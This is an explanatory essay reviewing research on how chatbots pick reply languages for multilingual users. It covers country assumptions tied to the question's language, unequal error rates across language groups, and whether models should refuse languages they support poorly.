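This experiment is only weak evidence that bilingual users prefer chatbots that reciprocate their language choices, which is what Kim and colleagues cite it for. Among the 64 participants who mixed languages themselves, the chatbot that always mixed scored slightly higher for human-likeness than the one that adapted (5.5 against 5.38). Opinions of the adaptive chatbot varied less, so Bawa and colleagues recommend adapting, as the choice least likely to annoy anyone, when a developer doesn't know what users want.

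A chatbot that mixes languages badly can hurt users' performance as well as annoy them. In *Strategies of code switching in human machine dialogs*, 389 English–Spanish bilinguals played 1,556 rounds of a map game with a chatbot, and they did worse when it switched languages at random or ungrammatically.

For *Toward a Multilingual Conversational Agent* (2023), Yunjae Choi, Minha Lee and Sangsu Lee held a design workshop with people who mix languages. According to Zhu and Zhao, the participants wanted voice assistants that could understand and speak mixed language. Kim and colleagues add that such users feel excluded when an assistant can't handle the way they talk.

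Users' preferences don't support a single rule for the reply language, and one person's preference can change within a conversation. One of the people Zhu and Zhao interviewed finds subjects related to his culture easier to discuss in his native language. Another starts in Portuguese and switches to English when he can express himself better in it. A third is content with a reply in the language of the prompt and cares more about whether the answer is correct.

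Zhu and Zhao then built a prototype that lets users change the language of a phrase, a message or a whole conversation. Twelve Chinese–English bilinguals tried it and felt less need to restrain their usual language habits. The chatbot doesn't have to guess which language users want, but users have to correct it themselves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether people prefer a chatbot that follows the language of their latest message or one that keeps to the language of the conversation.

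### Who the studies leave out

Bawa and colleagues required participants to be proficient in English, which excluded most Indians. Their paper reports that only 10.6% of India's population is literate in English. The participants had responded to flyers on social media. Their average age was about 25, and two thirds were men. Zhu and Zhao recruited their ten interviewees through a university mailing list, and all of them were fluent in English.

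Almost everyone in these studies could therefore have read an English reply. None of the studies included the people with the most to lose, such as someone who asks about a medicine in Arabic and can't read the English answer.

Chat logs have a similar gap. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a website where visitors test chatbots against each other, and compared their mix of languages with estimates for all internet users.

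| Language | Conversations in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 458 | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 11 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Arabic | 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The sample had one conversation in Arabic, but it would have had about 31 if it had matched internet users. It comes from a site for comparing models, whose visitors aren't typical chatbot users, so the low count doesn't mean that hardly any Arabic speakers use chatbots. But the visitors' votes also rank the models, so the ranking mostly reflects the preferences of people who write in English.

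Logs may also understate demand for a language because the chatbot handles it badly. Bush and colleagues observed students in Curaçao and Aruba, who most often named Papiamentu as their preferred language with family and friends, Dutch at university, and English with AI. A developer who looked only at their chats might conclude that few of them wanted Papiamentu.

A common defence of English replies is that some users prefer them. Some do, and for a student who learned a subject from English textbooks, the preference may have nothing to do with the chatbot. But a Papiamentu speaker may have come to prefer English because the chatbot answers Papiamentu in Spanish. Surveying users can't separate these explanations, but giving them a chatbot that is equally good in English and their own language could. Anyone who prefers English can usually get it by writing in English, while a Papiamentu speaker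 who gets Spanish replies has no comparable way to get replies in Papiamentu.

### Three ways to misrepresent a user

A chatbot can go against a user's unstated preference, for instance by answering an English question in Korean because the question contains a few Korean nouns. It can treat the user's choice of language as a sign of their nationality or culture. It can also use another community's sources or norms in place of the user's own, for instance by answering a British employee's question about unfair dismissal with American law.

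Ignoring the language a user wants is the only failure that always shows in the language of the reply. An answer in flawless Chinese can be about the wrong country and still pass a test of language fidelity.

### Language as a sign of country

The answers to many questions depend on which country the user means. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts of this kind, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. They sent them to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek's chat model. An annotator who could not see which model wrote each answer recorded whose rules the answer described.

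The table compares answers without a system prompt to answers under an instruction to give only one response. Each row gives percentages of answers.

| System prompt | Models from | Question in | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
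| None | China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | US | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | China | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | China | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

All seven models defaulted to Chinese rules more often when the question was in Chinese, and to American rules more often when it was in English. The developer's country mattered much less than the language of the question.

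Without a system prompt, people who asked in Chinese were also less likely to learn that the rules vary by country. About half of the answers in Chinese assumed China, while only about a quarter of the answers in English assumed the United States. Most of the English answers compared several countries or stayed general.

Wang and Suresh conclude that pressure to give one answer makes models commit to a single country. That is clearly true in English, where the share of answers that assumed the United States rose to 74.5% across all seven models. It isn't true of the Chinese-developed models in Chinese, where the share that assumed China fell from 61.7% to 46.1% because more answers named no country.

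A model that assumes people writing in Mandarin live in China will usually be right, because most of them do. But the errors all fall on those who live elsewhere, including immigrants and international students. They are often new to the local system, so they are also the least likely to notice that an answer describes the wrong country's system.

The study measured what the models wrote, and nobody knows how many people would act on such an answer. Real questions usually contain more context than a five-word prompt. The comparison also cannot fully isolate the effect of language, since a company may add hidden instructions that vary with the language. The labels are reasonably reliable, as a second person who labelled 150 of the answers agreed with the first on 125.

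Wang and Suresh propose that the model ask where the user lives, or at least begin its answer by naming the country it assumes. They admit that constant questions would be tiresome. But naming the assumed country takes only a few words and would let a Chinese speaker in Germany see the problem immediately.

### Other people's norms

Advice can change with the language even when no law is involved. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) put 20 questions to five small or medium-sized open models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The questions covered subjects such as health, business and education, and had no cultural cues. The researchers translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. For most answers, that model picked the culture associated with the original language.

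Its options were Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American and Jewish, with no neutral choice. An answer that would apply anywhere could therefore have been labelled Indian because it mentioned rupees once, so the result probably overstates how much the advice differed. The difference can also be welcome, since a shopkeeper in Delhi presumably wants business advice that fits India.

Factual accuracy also varies with the language of the question. When Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 questions about the customs of 29 regions, Qwen3 14B's accuracy on each country depended on the language used. Adding random strings of characters to the prompts did not produce comparable variation, so the effect was more than ordinary sensitivity to wording.

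English speakers outside the United States face a different version of the problem, because the norms that come with their language are often American. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season in which accountants had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. Answers can also rely on sources from another community. Östling and Kurfalı tested models with contradictory news reports and found that the models seldom chose the Russian version unless the question was in Russian.

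Correcting both problems at once is hard. If a model uses an Indian context for every question in Hindi, its answers will be based on the assumption that everyone who writes Hindi lives in India. Using the same context for every language avoids that assumption, but the context will probably be American. The language of the question isn't enough to determine the right context, which is a good reason for the model to ask the user or state its assumption.

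### Comparing error rates across groups

Any chatbot will sometimes use the wrong language. The fairness complaint is that this happens to some groups much more often than to others, and an average over all users can hide this difference.

Suppose one group of users gets a wrong-language reply to 1% of its messages and another group to 10%. If errors are independent, the chance that a person gets at least one such reply over 20 messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, in the first group and 1 − 0.90²⁰, or 88%, in the second. Wrong-language replies are therefore a normal part of using the product only for the second group. If the first group sends 95% of all messages, the overall error rate is only 1.45%, and a developer who looks only at that rate will think the product works for nearly everyone.

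These rates are invented, but gaps of roughly this size may exist. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, several models' language fidelity on long-form writing was more than ten points lower in the lowest-resource languages than in the highest-resource ones, although errors by the language identifier account for part of the difference.

Real errors are not independent, because one person tends to write in the same language about similar things. In the extreme case, a 10% error rate could mean that the chatbot fails every time for a tenth of the group and never for the rest. Only 10% of people would then encounter the problem, rather than 88%, but they could not use the chatbot at all. A fair comparison therefore needs the spread of errors across users as well as each group's average.

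It also needs the cost of an error:

expected cost per message = error rate × cost of one error.

If the second group's errors are ten times as common and each takes three times as long to fix, that group spends 30 times as long per message fixing errors, on average. A user who reads English can skim an English reply or ask again, but one who doesn't may be unable to tell what went wrong.

The two factors probably often go together. The World Bank points out that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have little text online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. It adds that AI is therefore less useful where information is already hard to get. But the two factors don't go together for every group with a high error rate. Many Fongbe speakers also read French, so a French reply is less of a problem for them than an English reply would be for a Korean speaker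 who knows no English.

Equal error rates would not guarantee equal service either, because a model could answer every Yoruba prompt in Yoruba and still write the language badly.

### Whether an English answer is sometimes better

The strongest reason to answer in English is that the model's answers may be worse in the user's language. Jain and Chopra tested five models, and an AI judge rated the advice from all five best in English and consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. A Hindi speaker who can read English might therefore get better advice in English.

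One of their checks suggests that writing the answer in English and then translating it could get around this. To find out whether the judge was biased against Hindi, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. The advantage therefore came from how the model had composed the answer, and it survived translation, so the user could have had the better advice in Hindi. Models that reason in English and answer in the user's language work on the same principle.

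The check used small open models and only one language besides English. It would probably fail where translation is poor. For a language like Fongbe, the choice may be between a bad answer in Fongbe and a good one in French.

Even then, the better quality of the French answer is a reason to offer it but only a weak reason to impose it, because only the user knows whether they can read French. The chatbot could answer as well as it can in Fongbe and add one line offering the same answer in French. A user who didn't want the offer would lose almost nothing.

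### Finding out what a chatbot supports

A user who knew in advance that a chatbot was weak in Fongbe could plan around it, but this is hard to find out. For the five models they tested, Mukherjee and colleagues found no complete list of supported languages that they could check the models' own answers against. Their broader claim that no major provider publishes such a list is too sweeping, since Cohere designed its Aya 23 models for 23 particular languages.

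Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, since the languages it lists change with the wording of the question. The length of the list also doesn't reliably show how capable the model is. Across all the wordings the researchers tried, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 different languages and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named only 18, yet Gemini had the highest fidelity of the five models in the lowest-resource languages. Llama 4 Maverick named 183 languages, but the identifier confirmed only 134 of them.

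Asking a model directly about a single language is only a little better. The researchers asked each model whether it could write or speak the languages it had written at least once, and gave it a sentence in each one to identify. The models did better on the yes-or-no question than on identification, so a model may say yes about a language it can't reliably recognise.

Chatbots also don't usually decline requests they can't handle well. The models rarely declined even when allowed to, and only the open models regularly refused requests for a story or a conversation. People therefore discover the limits by getting bad replies, which those who speak the language can at least recognise. A nurse who uses a chatbot to write instructions for a patient in a language the nurse can't read has no way to tell from the text whether the instructions are wrong.

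Mukherjee and colleagues want providers to publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, with separate scores for quality and safety. Where a model is unreliable, they want it to refuse openly and suggest using a better-supported language or asking a person. An open refusal is more honest than a fluent answer full of errors, and it may well be the right response to a question about the dose of a medicine.

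But refusal also excludes people, mainly those whom chatbots already serve worst. In the paper's example, a model that is excellent in Spanish and Portuguese may understand a request in Mirandese or Asturian, two small related languages, but write them badly. If it refused these languages altogether, their speakers would lose the benefit of being understood. It could instead answer a Mirandese question in Portuguese and explain why, and refuse only when the task was to write in Mirandese. The paper recognises that refusals might have to depend on the task, and asks providers to at least be open about how they decide when to refuse.

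A chatbot can reliably refuse a language only if it can recognise the language and judge its own ability in it. Models are poor at both in the languages they might need to refuse, so a strict policy could turn away people whom the model would have served well. For everyday requests, attempting an answer with a plain warning seems a better default than refusing.

### What developers' rules say

Published rules could at least tell users which language to expect, but existing ones can be very general. Anthropic states that Claude infers the reply language from the conversation. If a person has been writing in Arabic and then asks a question in English, a reply in either language could fit that statement, so nobody could use it to show that the reply was wrong.

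A rule that outsiders could test would rank the cues for choosing the reply language. It might put an explicit request first, followed by the language of any text the user wants edited, the grammar of the latest message, and the language of the conversation so far. The Korean and English annotators' choices fit the middle of this order. People might reasonably disagree about where the conversation's language ranks, and a developer could let users change the order.

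Mukherjee and colleagues ask for a similar rule about refusals, specifying in which languages and for which tasks a model should decline. Without one, a user who asks for Fongbe and gets French cannot tell whether the model fell back on French deliberately or by mistake.
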